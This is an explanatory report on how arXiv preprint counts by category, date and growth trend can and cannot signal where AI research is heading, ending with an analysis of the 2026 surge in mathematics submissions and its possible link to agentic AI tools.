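# arXiv preprint volume and topic trends as signals of AI research direction

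## What arXiv is and what its paper counts could show

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online server on which researchers post their papers for anyone to read. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991, on a computer under a desk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for colleagues who had until then passed drafts around by email. Cornell University hosted it for decades, and in July 2026 it became an independent nonprofit. It takes papers in eight fields, among them physics, mathematics, computer science and statistics, and holds more than three million of them. In September 2026 alone it received over 40,000 submissions, a record at the time.

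Most public research on artificial intelligence (AI) appears on arXiv first. Every paper there has a date and a subject label, which makes it easy for analysts to count papers by category, keyword or task to judge where AI research is heading. Whether that works depends on why the totals rise. They can rise because more people are doing research, because a subject has become fashionable, or because AI systems can do more than they could a year ago.

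Most papers on arXiv are preprints, which are research papers made public before, or without, peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper for a journal or conference. According to *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023), some authors post a paper only after a journal or conference has accepted it, to give more people access, so its arXiv date comes late. In computing, papers usually appear on arXiv first. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv later appear in a peer-reviewed venue. For preprints in general, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) give a figure of around 40%.

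### How a paper gets onto arXiv

An author first registers for an account. Anyone new to a category may also need an endorsement, a statement from an established arXiv author in the field that the newcomer belongs there. The endorser should know the person or look at the paper, but does not have to check that the work is correct. Until January 2026, newcomers with an email address at a reputable institution did not need an endorsement (Library Learning Space, 2026).

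The author then uploads the paper, normally as source files in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics and much of computer science, and arXiv's software turns these into a readable document. arXiv's moderators, who are hundreds of volunteer experts, check that submissions are in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers. According to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page, a moderator may check ten papers in about ten minutes on a typical day. A moderator who sees no problem does nothing, and the paper goes up. Moderators can decline a paper or move it to another category, but they do not referee it. A count of arXiv papers can therefore include unsound work that looked like research in the right field. arXiv tightened its rules in 2026, including by introducing a year's suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output (CERN Courier, 2026).

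arXiv announces papers in batches. Under the *Submission Guidelines*, a paper that arrives by 14:00 US Eastern time generally becomes public at 20:00. arXiv makes no announcements on Fridays or Saturdays, and moderators hold some papers for days or weeks. These delays affect monthly counts because, according to *Availability of submissions*, a paper's permanent identifier takes the month of first announcement, not submission. A paper submitted at 15:00 on Friday 29 May 2026 would normally be announced on Monday 1 June and count for June.

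Authors can replace a paper with a corrected version, and the old version stays on record, but revisions do not add to the number of papers. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. It has gone through seven versions, the last in August 2023, but still counts as one paper from June 2017.

### Why AI researchers post before peer review

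Pennekamp and colleagues write that researchers in fields such as machine learning have moved towards releasing preprints first. Zhou and colleagues asked fifteen academics in AI and human-computer interaction why, and thirteen mentioned visibility. Conferences release so many papers at once that any single one is easy to miss, and a preprint reaches readers and collects citations before the other papers come out. One doctoral student compared posting a preprint to insurance, since a paper that is not yet public loses citations to a rival paper that is.

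Another motive was priority, because a preprint puts a date on an idea and prevents a competitor who publishes it later from claiming it. Review is slow, and one assistant professor waited almost two years after an article was accepted for it to appear online. Seven participants complained about the length of the process and eleven about the quality or strictness of the reviews. Participants also mentioned job applications, because an employer can read a preprint but not a manuscript under review. Nine of the fifteen regarded posting simply as what people in the field do.

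Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020) had already argued much of this case from within computer vision. They argued that posting before submission protects authors against independent rediscovery, theft of ideas and gatekeeping, and that early-career researchers gain from it especially. The main drawback they saw was that reviewers who know who wrote a paper favour well-known authors, but they judged this effect marginal.

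Fifteen interviews cannot show how common each motive is, and the participants ranged from five who posted everything they wrote to two who had never posted anything. Still, most of these motives would lead a researcher to post a modest result as readily as an important one. Several participants also said they used to wait for acceptance but now post earlier, partly because conferences have dropped rules against it. If many authors make that change in the same year, that year's count will rise even without any additional research.

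### The categories that hold AI work

arXiv has no single section for AI. Six of its categories hold most of the work, and their names can mislead. The descriptions below follow arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*, except for the last, which is a plain gloss.

| Category | Name | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| cs.LG | Machine Learning | All aspects of machine learning research, and also applications of its methods |
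| cs.CL | Computation and Language | Natural language processing, the home of most work on language models |
| cs.CV | Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition | Image processing, pattern recognition, scene understanding |
| cs.RO | Robotics | Robotics |
| cs.AI | Artificial Intelligence | AI other than vision, robotics, machine learning, multi-agent systems and language, e.g. planning, theorem proving and knowledge representation |
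| stat.ML | Machine Learning (statistics) | Machine learning from the side of statistics |

By its official description, then, cs.AI is what remains of AI after the largest branches have gone elsewhere.

arXiv files every paper under one primary category and may also list it in others, called cross-lists. The author proposes both, and moderators can change them. *Attention Is All You Need* has cs.CL as its primary category and cs.LG as its only cross-list. An analyst who tracked only cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category, would have missed the paper that introduced the transformer.

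Including cross-lists can change the count of cs.AI papers a lot. In arXiv's computer science listing for March 2026, *Authors and titles for March 2026* (2026), none of the first fifty entries has cs.AI as its primary category, but thirty are cross-listed there. Of those thirty, thirteen have machine learning as their primary category and eleven have Computers and Society (cs.CY), including papers on what teachers want from classroom chatbots and on how firms should classify their systems under EU law. The first entries of a month are not a random sample, and the full month would look less extreme. Still, readers of a finished chart may never see which counting rule was used. arXiv's own monthly totals for computer science, in *Article statistics for 2025*, include cross-lists.

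### Count, growth rate and share

After choosing which papers to include, an analyst can express the result in three ways. The count is the number of papers in a period. The growth rate is the percentage change in the count from one period to the next. The topic share is the number of papers on a topic divided by the total number of papers in the same collection and period. These measures can diverge widely.

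| Year | Papers on the topic | All papers | Growth rate of the topic | Topic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10,000 | – | 2.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 25,000 | 100% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 600 | 30,000 | 50% | 2.0% |

In year 2 the topic's paper count doubles, but its share falls to 80% of its earlier value because the whole collection grows by a factor of 2.5 (2 / 2.5 = 0.8). A topic's share falls whenever the topic grows more slowly than the rest of the collection, however fast the topic grows. In year 3 the topic adds another 200 papers. Its growth rate halves, which looks like a slowdown, but its share recovers because growth in the rest of the collection slows even more.

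A topic's paper count shows how much there is to read. Its share of papers is a better measure of whether it is gaining on other topics, because the share cancels out growth that affects all topics equally. But a boom in one topic lowers the share of every other topic, even those whose researchers are as busy as before.

### Effort, attention and capability

None of these figures explains why a number rises. There are three candidates, and each would leave a somewhat different trace.

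Effort is the people, working hours, money and computing power that go into research. If the count measured effort, it would rise roughly in line with the number of active authors, and papers per author would stay flat. It would also change slowly, because doctoral students take years to train. Papers would appear when projects finished, so the count would lag the decision to start work by the length of a project and lead journal and conference publication by the length of review. However, better writing tools or a habit of splitting one result among several papers would raise the count without any more effort.

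Attention means how many researchers are watching a subject and want others to see them working on it. If paper counts reflect attention, they should jump within months of a visible event, such as a famous paper or a product launch. The jump would be confined to the subject of that event, would come partly at the expense of neighbouring subjects, and would fade when interest moved on. The count would trail the event by about as long as it takes to write a quick paper. Zhou and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who described much the same behaviour. He recalled that researchers used to spend a year on a good problem, but said that hype on social media now had them looking for "low-hanging fruit". Attention can later turn into effort if researchers drawn by the fashion keep working on the problem.

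Capability is what AI systems can do, and researchers measure it directly, for example with test scores or the length of the tasks a system completes. If paper counts measured capability, they would rise and stall with test scores, and systems would improve most in the subjects whose literature grew fastest. The timing is harder to predict than for effort or attention, because papers that introduce a method come before the products that use it, while papers that test or apply a finished model come after its release.

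*Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, adds one paper to the count for June 2017, the same as any other paper posted that month. Yet its model scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points above the best earlier results. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches human ones. The many papers that took up the transformer came later, so counting them can confirm that a shift has happened but could not have given warning of the first step.

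In practice, the three often change together. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, demonstrated a capability, drew a great deal of attention and gave companies and funders a reason to spend more. The surge in AI preprints that followed, which Zhou and colleagues mention, is consistent with all three explanations. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond the paper count, above all the number of active authors, test scores and the order of events.

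How much this matters depends on the decision. A forecaster trying to date a future AI capability needs a count that changes before the capability does. Funders deciding where the next grant would do the most good want to measure research effort, but a small share of papers could mean either that a subject is neglected or that researchers have exhausted it. A policy analyst has to choose which techniques to study before they are widely used, so even a measure of attention may be enough if it changes early. arXiv also publishes *Submissions by Institution*, a ranking by average yearly submissions, to help universities see how their researchers use the server.

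For a researcher choosing a subject, a steep rise in a topic's paper count is partly a warning about crowding. An AI doctoral student interviewed by Zhou and colleagues recalled two highly similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart.

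## Defining and collecting the counts

Of the papers submitted to arXiv in September 2026, about 6,000 carry the artificial intelligence label (cs.AI), 5,700 the machine learning label (cs.LG) and 2,900 the computation and language label (cs.CL). The physicist Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, obtained these figures from arXiv's API, which lets a program search the archive and retrieve records or totals. Because one paper can carry all three labels, the three categories together held anywhere between 6,008 and 14,618 different papers, depending on the overlap. An analyst who wants a single figure has to settle the categories, the treatment of cross-lists, the date and the removal of duplicates, in that order, and then record the exact query and when it ran.

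### Categories and cross-lists

The choice of categories depends on the question. Someone tracking AI research as a whole would normally start from the six categories described earlier, while someone following language models might begin with cs.CL and cs.LG. Adding categories catches more AI papers filed outside the main ones, but also more work that merely applies AI to something else. The list has to stay the same for every year on the chart.

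Counting by primary category puts each paper in one category, so the shares add up to 100%. But a paper on a language model that makes plans could reasonably go under cs.AI, cs.CL or cs.LG, and if authors' habits drift from one to another, the primary counts will change even if research topics have not. Counts that include cross-lists are less exposed to this, but they count some papers more than once, and a fashionable category may attract cross-lists from papers only loosely connected to it.

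The safest course is to collect every paper that carries the label, record its primary category, and publish counts both for all labelled papers and for those with the label as their primary category. A widening gap between the two counts is a sign that filing habits have changed. Analysts who do not choose a count will get their tool's default, and a category search through the API includes cross-lists. *On the Use of ArXiv as a Dataset* (Clement, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2019) explains that the first category listed in arXiv's bulk metadata, which contains the titles, authors, dates and labels of all its papers but not the text, is the primary one.

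### The date of the first version

Counting papers by the wrong submission date can show growth that did not happen. In the blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) reported in February that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics (hep-th) had nearly doubled in a couple of months. The figures came from arXiv's search page, which offers the submission dates of a paper's original version and its most recent one. Woit had used the most recent date, and added counts by original date after a reader, Jerry Ling, pointed this out.

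| hep-th papers in December | By most recent version | By original version |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 634 | 800 |
| 2023 | 684 | 811 |
| 2024 | 780 | 815 |
| 2025 | 1,192 | 855 |

Between December 2024 and December 2025, the count rose by 53% when papers were dated by their most recent version and by 5% when they were dated by their original submission. Each revision gives a paper a new most recent date, which moves it from the month it first appeared to a later one. Many authors revise within weeks to fix errors and again, much later, after a journal has accepted the paper. Recent months therefore contain many papers that have had their first revision but not their last. In a year or so, many of these papers will have been revised again, and the peak will have shifted to later months. Woit's corrected figures still show some real growth, with January up by 13% on the year before.

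Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, describes using an AI coding agent to check the original numbers. Within minutes, the agent confirmed all but one, which was off by two. But it had repeated the original search, including its error, which Chang found only after trying the other date option. The economist who blogs as paulgp warns of the same problem. With the correct dates, the number of machine learning papers grew by 18% a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026.

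The date to use for each paper is that of version 1. The API gives this date in the "published" field, not "updated", and the bulk snapshot lists it with the dates of any later versions. The month in a paper's identifier is only a rough substitute because it is the month of announcement.

A paper counted under its first submission date may have an abstract that was revised later. According to arXiv's page *Open Archives Initiative (OAI)*, its interface for harvesting metadata exposes only the most recent version of each article. If an author posted a paper in 2019 and added a term to the abstract in 2023 that nobody used in 2019, a keyword search will find that term in a paper dated 2019, and the topic will seem to have started earlier than it did.

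### Duplicates and categories with two names

Every arXiv paper has one identifier, which all its versions and category listings share. To remove duplicates, the analyst strips the version suffix (such as "v2") and keeps each identifier once. An analyst who needs only a total can instead run a single API query for papers in any of the chosen categories, which counts each paper once.

Three subjects need more care because arXiv gives each two names, in different fields. Numerical analysis is both math.NA and cs.NA, systems and control is both eess.SY and cs.SY (eess stands for electrical engineering and systems science), and information theory is both cs.IT and math.IT. Contaldi found that the API indexes such papers only under math.NA, eess.SY and cs.IT.

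This can cause searches to miss papers. A search for everything in computer science finds a numerical analysis paper only if it has another computer science label, which only about a fifth of them do. A search for everything in mathematics likewise misses information theory papers unless they have a second mathematics label. In a dataset that lists both names, anyone who adds up totals by category, or adds computer science to mathematics, will count those papers twice.

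None of the six main AI categories has a second name, so this problem doesn't affect a count of AI papers alone. But AI's share of all computer science papers, or a comparison of computer science with mathematics, depends partly on where numerical analysis and information theory are counted.

### Recording the query and the day

The same query can give different answers on different days. In *API Response has incorrect "updated" date*, a thread on the API's discussion forum, Rutar (2025) reported that the "updated" date the API returned for a paper had changed overnight. Another user in the thread, Michał Parniak, said a query for the newest quantum physics papers was suddenly returning papers from 2020. In *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, Maltzan (2026) told users in May 2026 that the API was under very heavy load and producing server errors, and that arXiv planned to replace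 it. A script that treats an error as an empty result will record zero papers for the month it queried.

Saving the exact query, the date it ran and, if possible, the raw results helps keep counts comparable. In 2019, Clement and colleagues published a frozen copy of arXiv's metadata, without the abstracts, partly because arXiv can add categories and change records later. Earlier researchers had each used a different subset of arXiv, which made their results hard to compare. If the wording of a query changes even slightly, the new counts belong in a separate series.

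The collection date also affects the last point on a chart if the month is incomplete. On 23 October 2026, arXiv's published count for that month was 31,672, which would have looked like a fall of more than a fifth from September's record. The total for the full month was about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), and was higher than September's.

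### What each source leaves out

The simplest source for arXiv as a whole is its page *Monthly Submissions*, which charts the total for every month since August 1991 and offers the numbers as a downloadable file, but does not break them down by category. The page calls these "new submissions received", but they seem to include only papers that arXiv accepted, not those that moderators turned down. On 12 March 2026 the page listed 2,980,812 submissions, a figure that excluded 2,431 articles arXiv had taken over from elsewhere and 156 deleted articles. The submissions and the articles taken over from elsewhere add up to 2,983,243, exactly the number of articles the page listed as available on the server.

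The API can break counts down by category, date and keyword, but its totals are slightly lower than the published ones. For September 2026, Contaldi's queries returned 39,267 papers against a published total of 40,363, a shortfall of 2.7% that Contaldi attributes to withdrawn papers and reclassification. That is too small to matter for a trend over several years, though it could matter when comparing two adjacent months. The API also does not identify the account that submitted a paper, so an analyst checking whether a few people are posting many papers has to rely on author names, and any one of a paper's authors may have uploaded it. Contaldi's analysis needed about 1,100 count queries and some 12,000 full records, which took about 80 minutes to retrieve because arXiv limits the rate of requests.

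For repeated work on large numbers of papers, the bulk metadata are usually better. arXiv's *bulk data* page lists several ways to get the metadata or the papers themselves, including the harvesting interface, which arXiv updates every night, and a copy of the dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. Clement and colleagues downloaded the metadata on 1 March 2019 and found 1,506,500 records. All had authors, an abstract, categories and a version history, and 99% also gave the submitter's public name, which the API does not supply. Two people can share a name, so it does not reliably identify an account. Only 40% of the records had a journal reference, and arXiv does not check that field, so a missing reference is poor evidence that a paper never passed peer review.

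None of these sources contains rejected papers. If moderators become stricter, the count of posted papers will grow more slowly even if researchers submit as much as before, and no one will be able to tell from the public data whether moderation or submissions changed.

Datasets that other researchers have drawn from arXiv can leave out far more. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), for example, uses the Kaggle copy but takes at most 500 papers a month from each of four fields. An even sample suits its purpose, which was to estimate how much of the literature AI systems had written. But a monthly count of the computer science papers in that sample would stay at 500 through one of the fastest expansions in arXiv's history.

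### The sixfold rise in cs.AI

On 1 October 2026 arXiv announced a limit on how many papers each person may submit. The announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), states that total submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, a factor of 1.96. It also includes a separate chart for cs.AI. 闻 (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and Avasthi (2026), in a blog post critical of the limit, report that this chart showed cs.AI growing more than sixfold in two years while other categories roughly doubled.

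Contaldi's counts show much less growth. The number of cs.AI papers from January to September, including cross-lists, rose by 40.5% in 2025 and 42.7% in 2026. That is a factor of 2.0 over two years (1.405 × 1.427), about a third of the reported figure.

Part of the gap could come from the choice of months. For arXiv as a whole, the growth factor is 1.96 between one September and another but only 1.52 between January–September totals, because growth was fastest at the end of the period. If the same correction applied to cs.AI, its factor would rise from 2.0 to about 2.6. Starting the comparison in January 2024 would not close much of the gap either, since the 46.6% annual growth that Contaldi fits to cs.AI gives a factor of 2.8 from then until September 2026.

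A difference in counting rule could account for much more. Suppose arXiv's chart shows only papers with cs.AI as their primary category, and suppose, with invented numbers, that cs.AI had 500 primary papers and 2,500 cross-lists in September 2024, and 3,000 of each in September 2026. The primary count would have grown sixfold, while the count including cross-lists would have only doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000. This explanation requires the primary share of cs.AI papers to have roughly tripled, so that share could not have been above about a third in 2024. That would be a large change in two years, but it is possible in a category where so many papers are cross-lists.

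The chart may instead count submissions before moderators rejected some papers and moved others. This would fit the announcement's complaint, quoted by Gault (2026) in 404 Media, that many submissions now fall short of arXiv's requirements. But if this were the full explanation, the share of cs.AI submissions that moderators let through would have had to fall by about two-thirds, for example from 90% to 30%. arXiv would also have had to use a different rule for cs.AI than for its overall total, which is close to the number of papers the API finds on the server.

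The shift in primary filings looks like the likelier of the two explanations, though both may have played a part. None of the three reports of the announcement gives the chart's counting rule, so the gap remains unexplained. Anyone with the bulk metadata could test whether filings shifted by counting the papers that list cs.AI first in September 2024 and in September 2026. If that count grew sixfold, much of the rise would come from changes in where authors and moderators file papers, and anyone using the count to judge the direction of AI research would overstate the growth about threefold.

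Gault also wrongly applies the sixfold increase to computer science as a whole, writing that submissions "have sextupled in the computer science category". Computer science had 19,618 papers in September 2026, including cross-lists, so a sixfold rise since September 2024 would put that month's figure at about 3,270, or 16% of everything on arXiv. Contaldi's growth rates for computer science, 23.9% and then 33.0%, compound to a 1.65-fold increase.

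### Checking someone else's chart

- Look for the counting rule. If the category totals add up to more than the total for all papers, the chart includes cross-lists.
- Find out which date it uses. A steep rise confined to the last few months may come from dating papers by their latest version.
- Check that the final month was complete on the day of collection.
- See whether a growth figure compares two single months or the same stretch of each year, and try the other.
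- For a share, make sure that the topic and the total follow the same rule on cross-lists, and find out where a computer science total puts numerical analysis, control and information theory.
- Compare one month's total for all of arXiv with the published figure. A difference of 2% or 3% is normal, and a much larger one suggests a sample, missing data or a faulty query.
- Trace any striking number back to arXiv's own page, and read the label on the axis.
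- If the chart comes without its query and collection date, treat it as a lead to check.

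## Fitting the growth trend and finding where it breaks

*Article statistics for 2025* lists 8,432 new computer science papers on arXiv in January 2025 and 13,732 in October, a rise of 63%. Computer science was growing at about 24% a year, which would produce a rise of about 18% over those nine months. Both months had 23 weekdays, so most of the remaining difference comes from the time of year.

To estimate the underlying growth rate, an analyst has to separate it from seasonal and calendar effects, then decide whether the rate itself has changed. Contaldi does this for the whole archive and for about twenty groups of categories. He finds two dates since the pandemic when arXiv's growth sped up, and attributes them to different causes.

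### The model, term by term

Contaldi models the natural logarithm of the monthly count, because steady percentage growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In slightly simplified notation:

ln N = a + b·t + Σ cⱼ·max(0, t − τⱼ) + s(month) + w·ln(W / 21.75) + ε

N is the number of papers in a month, t is time in years, a sets the starting level, and b is the slope of the line. A slope of 0.086 means 9% growth a year, since e^0.086 is 1.09.

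The sum in the middle represents the breaks, the dates when the growth rate changes. Each break has a date τ and a change in slope c. Its term is zero before τ and changes linearly afterwards, so the line changes slope at τ without a gap. The model can therefore show growth speeding up or slowing down, but not a sudden jump.

The term s(month) is a fixed offset for each calendar month from February to December, relative to January. These eleven offsets absorb anything that recurs every year, such as teaching terms and holidays.

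W is the number of weekdays in the month, which varies between 20 and 23 and averages 21.75. Its effect needs a separate term because a given month has more weekdays in some years than in others. Contaldi estimates w at 0.87 for the whole archive, so a month with 23 weekdays gets about 13% more papers than a month with 20. Without this term, an analyst could mistake the effect of extra weekdays for growth.

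The last term, ε, is what the other terms don't explain. Contaldi chooses the values that minimize the sum of its squares over every month since January 2010. Contaldi sets two breaks by hand, in April 2020 and April 2021, to account for the extra papers during the pandemic and the correction that followed. A computer search finds any other breaks by trying every month.

### Seasons and conference deadlines

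Much of the seasonal pattern in computer science comes from conferences. In both 2025 and 2022 (*Article statistics for 2022*), preprint volume was lowest in January and highest in October, with smaller peaks in March and May. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and many post a paper when they submit it or finish the final version. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, collects final versions around March. Two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, have recently had submission deadlines in May and late September. In the week of 2023 when final versions were due for ACL, a leading language conference, about a quarter of the new AI papers in one sample mentioned ACL in their comments field.

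The monthly pattern also changes over time. *Scienceography* (2012) found that computer science submissions peaked in June and September, and mathematics submissions in October and November, with a lull in July and August. Contaldi's offsets stay the same from 2010 onwards, so they cannot capture a shift like the one from September to October. Computer science papers rose by 27% from September to October in 2022, but by only 7% in 2025. A deadline a few days nearer the end of a month could push many papers into the next month.

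The swings can be larger for a single category. *Authors and titles for September 2025* (2025) lists 2,212 entries in arXiv's computation and language category (cs.CL), and *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025) lists 2,666, a 21% increase in one month. The simplest protection against these swings is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier, or the same stretch of each year, as Contaldi does with totals for January to September.

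### When another break is justified

Adding a break always makes the line fit at least as well, because the line gains a place to bend. With enough breaks it would follow every accident in the data. Contaldi decides when to stop with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and charges for complexity:

BIC = n·ln(RSS / n) + p·ln n

Here n is the number of months, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and p is the number of estimated values in the model. A lower score is better. January 2010 to September 2026 is 201 months, and ln 201 is 5.3, so each extra value adds 5.3 points. To improve the score, it has to reduce the squared error by more than about 2.6%. A break arguably needs two extra values, its date and its change of slope, which would raise the required reduction to about 5%.

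By a common convention, an improvement of less than 2 points is negligible and one of more than 10 is very strong evidence. Contaldi also uses the 2-point limit to date the breaks, so the range for each date covers every month that scores within 2 points of the best one.

The formula treats each month as independent, which overstates the evidence, because a month above the line tends to be followed by another. The correlation between neighbouring months is 0.21. Contaldi therefore recalculates the scores as if there were about 131 months instead of 201, and the main breaks remain.

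### Growth rates from 2010 to 2025

From January 2010 to November 2022, monthly submissions to arXiv as a whole grew by 9.0% a year, and the typical month lay within about 5% of the fitted line. When that line is extended past November 2022, the actual counts are slightly below it in 2023, 9–12% above it in 2025 and 28–34% above it from January to September 2026.

The average combines very different rates. The table gives Contaldi's figures for the main AI categories and for two groups that exclude every paper with a computer science label. The last column shows how far the counts from December 2025 to September 2026 lay above or below each group's earlier trend.

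| Group | Trend per year, Jan 2022–Nov 2025 | Growth in Jan–Sep 2025 | Growth in Jan–Sep 2026 | Gap from trend after Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24.2% | 23.9% | 33.0% | +5.5% |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 17.7% | 20.0% | 25.3% | +5.5% |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 46.6% | 40.5% | 42.7% | −4.9% |
| Computation and language (cs.CL) | 44.1% | 21.0% | 19.2% | −21.0% |
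| Everything outside computer science | 8.1% | 10.4% | 27.6% | +17.1% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 6.1% | 43.6% | +26.5% |

The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where r is the annual growth rate. Computer science doubles in 3.2 years at 24.2% a year, while the rest of the archive takes 8.9 years at 8.1%.

arXiv's own yearly totals support the computer science figure. With cross-lists they rose from 81,991 in 2022 to 152,218 in 2025, or about 23% a year. For machine learning, paulgp's steady 18% a year matches Contaldi's trend, but Contaldi's figures of 20% for 2025 and 25% for 2026 suggest that the field has recently sped up.

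### The break in mid-2022

If the model can have only one break after the pandemic, the best date for it is the turn of 2022–2023, with a range from October 2022 to February 2023. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, in the middle of that range. The break improves the score by 83 points, which means it removes over a third of the squared error. Stopping the analysis at one break would therefore give seemingly excellent evidence that ChatGPT had sped up science.

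But allowing a second break improves the score by another 41 points and moves the first break back to mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. The single break had fallen between two changes more than three years apart.

Contaldi attributes the earlier change to the expansion of AI research, because the number of papers without a computer science label kept growing at about its old rate until late 2025. Chatbots may have changed the wording of papers in those fields, but until then they had not noticeably raised the number.

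The date of the break is less certain than the attribution. Contaldi says the mid-2022 break cannot be separated from the recovery after the pandemic, and the category counts start in January 2022, too late to show whether computer science sped up that summer. Total growth can accelerate even if every field grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing fields become a larger share of the total. Suppose computer science always grows at 24% and everything else at 8%. The total grows at 12% when computer science makes up a quarter of the archive, and at 16% when it makes up half. A model built from straight lines will represent this gradual acceleration as a break at a particular date. Computer science made up half of new papers in September 2026.

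So the first break is good evidence that AI research was driving arXiv's growth, but weak evidence of any particular event in mid-2022.

### The break in early 2026

The second break falls between December 2025 and February 2026, even when Contaldi leaves out the record month of September 2026. Unlike the first break, this one is stronger outside computer science, where a break in February 2026 improves the score by 92 points. The improvement is only 8 points in computer science as a whole, and cs.AI and cs.CL show no break in 2026.

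Mathematics changed most. Excluding papers with a computer science label, it grew from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Year-over-year growth in its monthly counts was about 15% until February. By May it had reached 32%, and in both June and July it stood at 46%. August's count was 79% higher than a year earlier, and September's was 108% higher. Statistics is 26% above its earlier trend, quantum physics 18%, economics 17%, condensed matter physics 12% and astrophysics 9%. Only quantitative biology is below its trend, by 12%.

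Computer science still supplied most of the additional papers. Between January–September 2025 and the same months of 2026, the other fields added 28,041 papers, nearly half of them in mathematics. Applying Contaldi's 33% growth to arXiv's counts for 2025 gives an increase of about 37,000 in computer science. The existing trend in computer science would have produced about three-quarters of that increase, whereas the other fields rose well above their trends.

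### More authors, and more of them working alone

A doubling of mathematics papers could come from more people writing, from each person writing more, or from people splitting into smaller teams. Contaldi uses the full author lists for the two Septembers to separate these causes. The number of papers equals the number of authors, times the average papers per author, divided by the average authors per paper, so the growth divides exactly among the three.

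| Mathematics | September 2025 | September 2026 | Part of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 15% |

Two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, which seems to conflict with arXiv's explanation for its new limit on submissions. In a statement that Gault reports, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small group of authors who submit many low-quality papers. The mathematics data show some sign of such a group, since the number of authors with more than five papers in the month rose from 3 to 53. But a larger sample tends to contain more such authors, and when Contaldi drew random samples from the 2026 data to match the size of the 2025 sample, the number was 8.

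Both accounts could be right. Dietterich describes the submissions that take up moderators' time, while Contaldi can see only the papers that moderators let through. If moderators reject prolific authors' submissions more often, those authors will make up a smaller share of the public record than of the moderation queue.

Single-author papers increased faster than multi-author papers. In mathematics, they made up a steady 28.8% of the total from January 2022 to November 2025, but 37.7% by September 2026. In January–September 2026, the number of single-author papers was up 70% on the year before in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics, while multi-author papers were up 33% and 13%. In quantitative biology, single-author papers rose by 44% even though the total fell by 3.4%, so tracking only the total would have missed the increase.

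Contaldi used experimental particle physics (hep-ex), where large collaborations publish their measurements together, as a comparison group and found no break in its single-author share in 2025 or 2026. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, also uses single-author papers to test whether AI is replacing human labour in science, but describes a change in how the thinking is divided within papers rather than in team size.

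### The case for agentic tools

Contaldi thinks the most likely cause of the second break is the arrival of agentic tools, AI systems that carry out long, multi-step work such as analysis, coding and drafting with little supervision. Several models built for this work came out in the last quarter of 2025, and the break followed two to four months later. No similar break followed earlier models, since adding a third break to the total anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 makes the score worse.

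The pattern across fields also fits, with the largest rise where researchers can do all their work at a desk and a smaller one where they need experiments or telescopes. Within mathematics, papers in differential geometry rose 2.9-fold in a year, while those in numerical analysis and optimisation, which involve more computing, rose 1.6-fold. In high-energy physics, theorists and experimenters share conferences and funders, yet growth in theory rose from 4.3% to 21.6% while growth in experiment fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. A tool that helps one person finish a project alone would also explain the single-author papers.

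Contaldi's own single-author paper is an example. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours, during which Contaldi intervened about 60 times. Contaldi estimates that the same analysis would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

The break dates in individual fields fit this explanation less well than the date for the total. The best single break is in September 2024 for astrophysics, December 2024 for economics and May 2025 for statistics, all before the tools in question appeared, and statistics is almost as far from its trend as mathematics is. In mathematics, the single-author share began to climb around September 2025, though the range for that date runs to November. Experimental particle physics, which was meant to serve as a contrast, is also about 15% above its earlier trend, although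 that trend is nearly flat and the monthly counts are noisy.

A survey Contaldi cites also counts against this explanation. In February 2026, economists and social scientists were the heaviest users of a popular agentic coding tool, and mathematicians were the lightest. Contaldi answers that what matters is how good the tools are at a field's central task, not how many people use one product. This is reasonable, since someone who wants help with a proof may not need a coding tool. But the explanation still lacks a direct measure of use in the field where it matters most.

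Later evidence partly fills that gap. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Mathematics submissions rose sharply over the same period. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. But Contaldi dates the mathematics break to March, when hardly any authors were acknowledging AI. Either many were using it without saying so, or something else started the rise in submissions.

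arXiv's rule changes of 2026 are an unlikely cause, because tighter rules should have reduced the count. An earlier change does weaken the comparison between fields, though. By Gault's account, arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. That was just before the other fields sped up, so some of the calm in computer science may be the result of stricter moderation.

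Agentic tools remain the best available explanation, with the strongest evidence in mathematics. An unrelated change that affected desk-based fields in early 2026 would produce much the same pattern, but Contaldi knows of no such change. The counts don't show which papers people wrote with the tools or whether those papers are good.

### Testing the trend on language research

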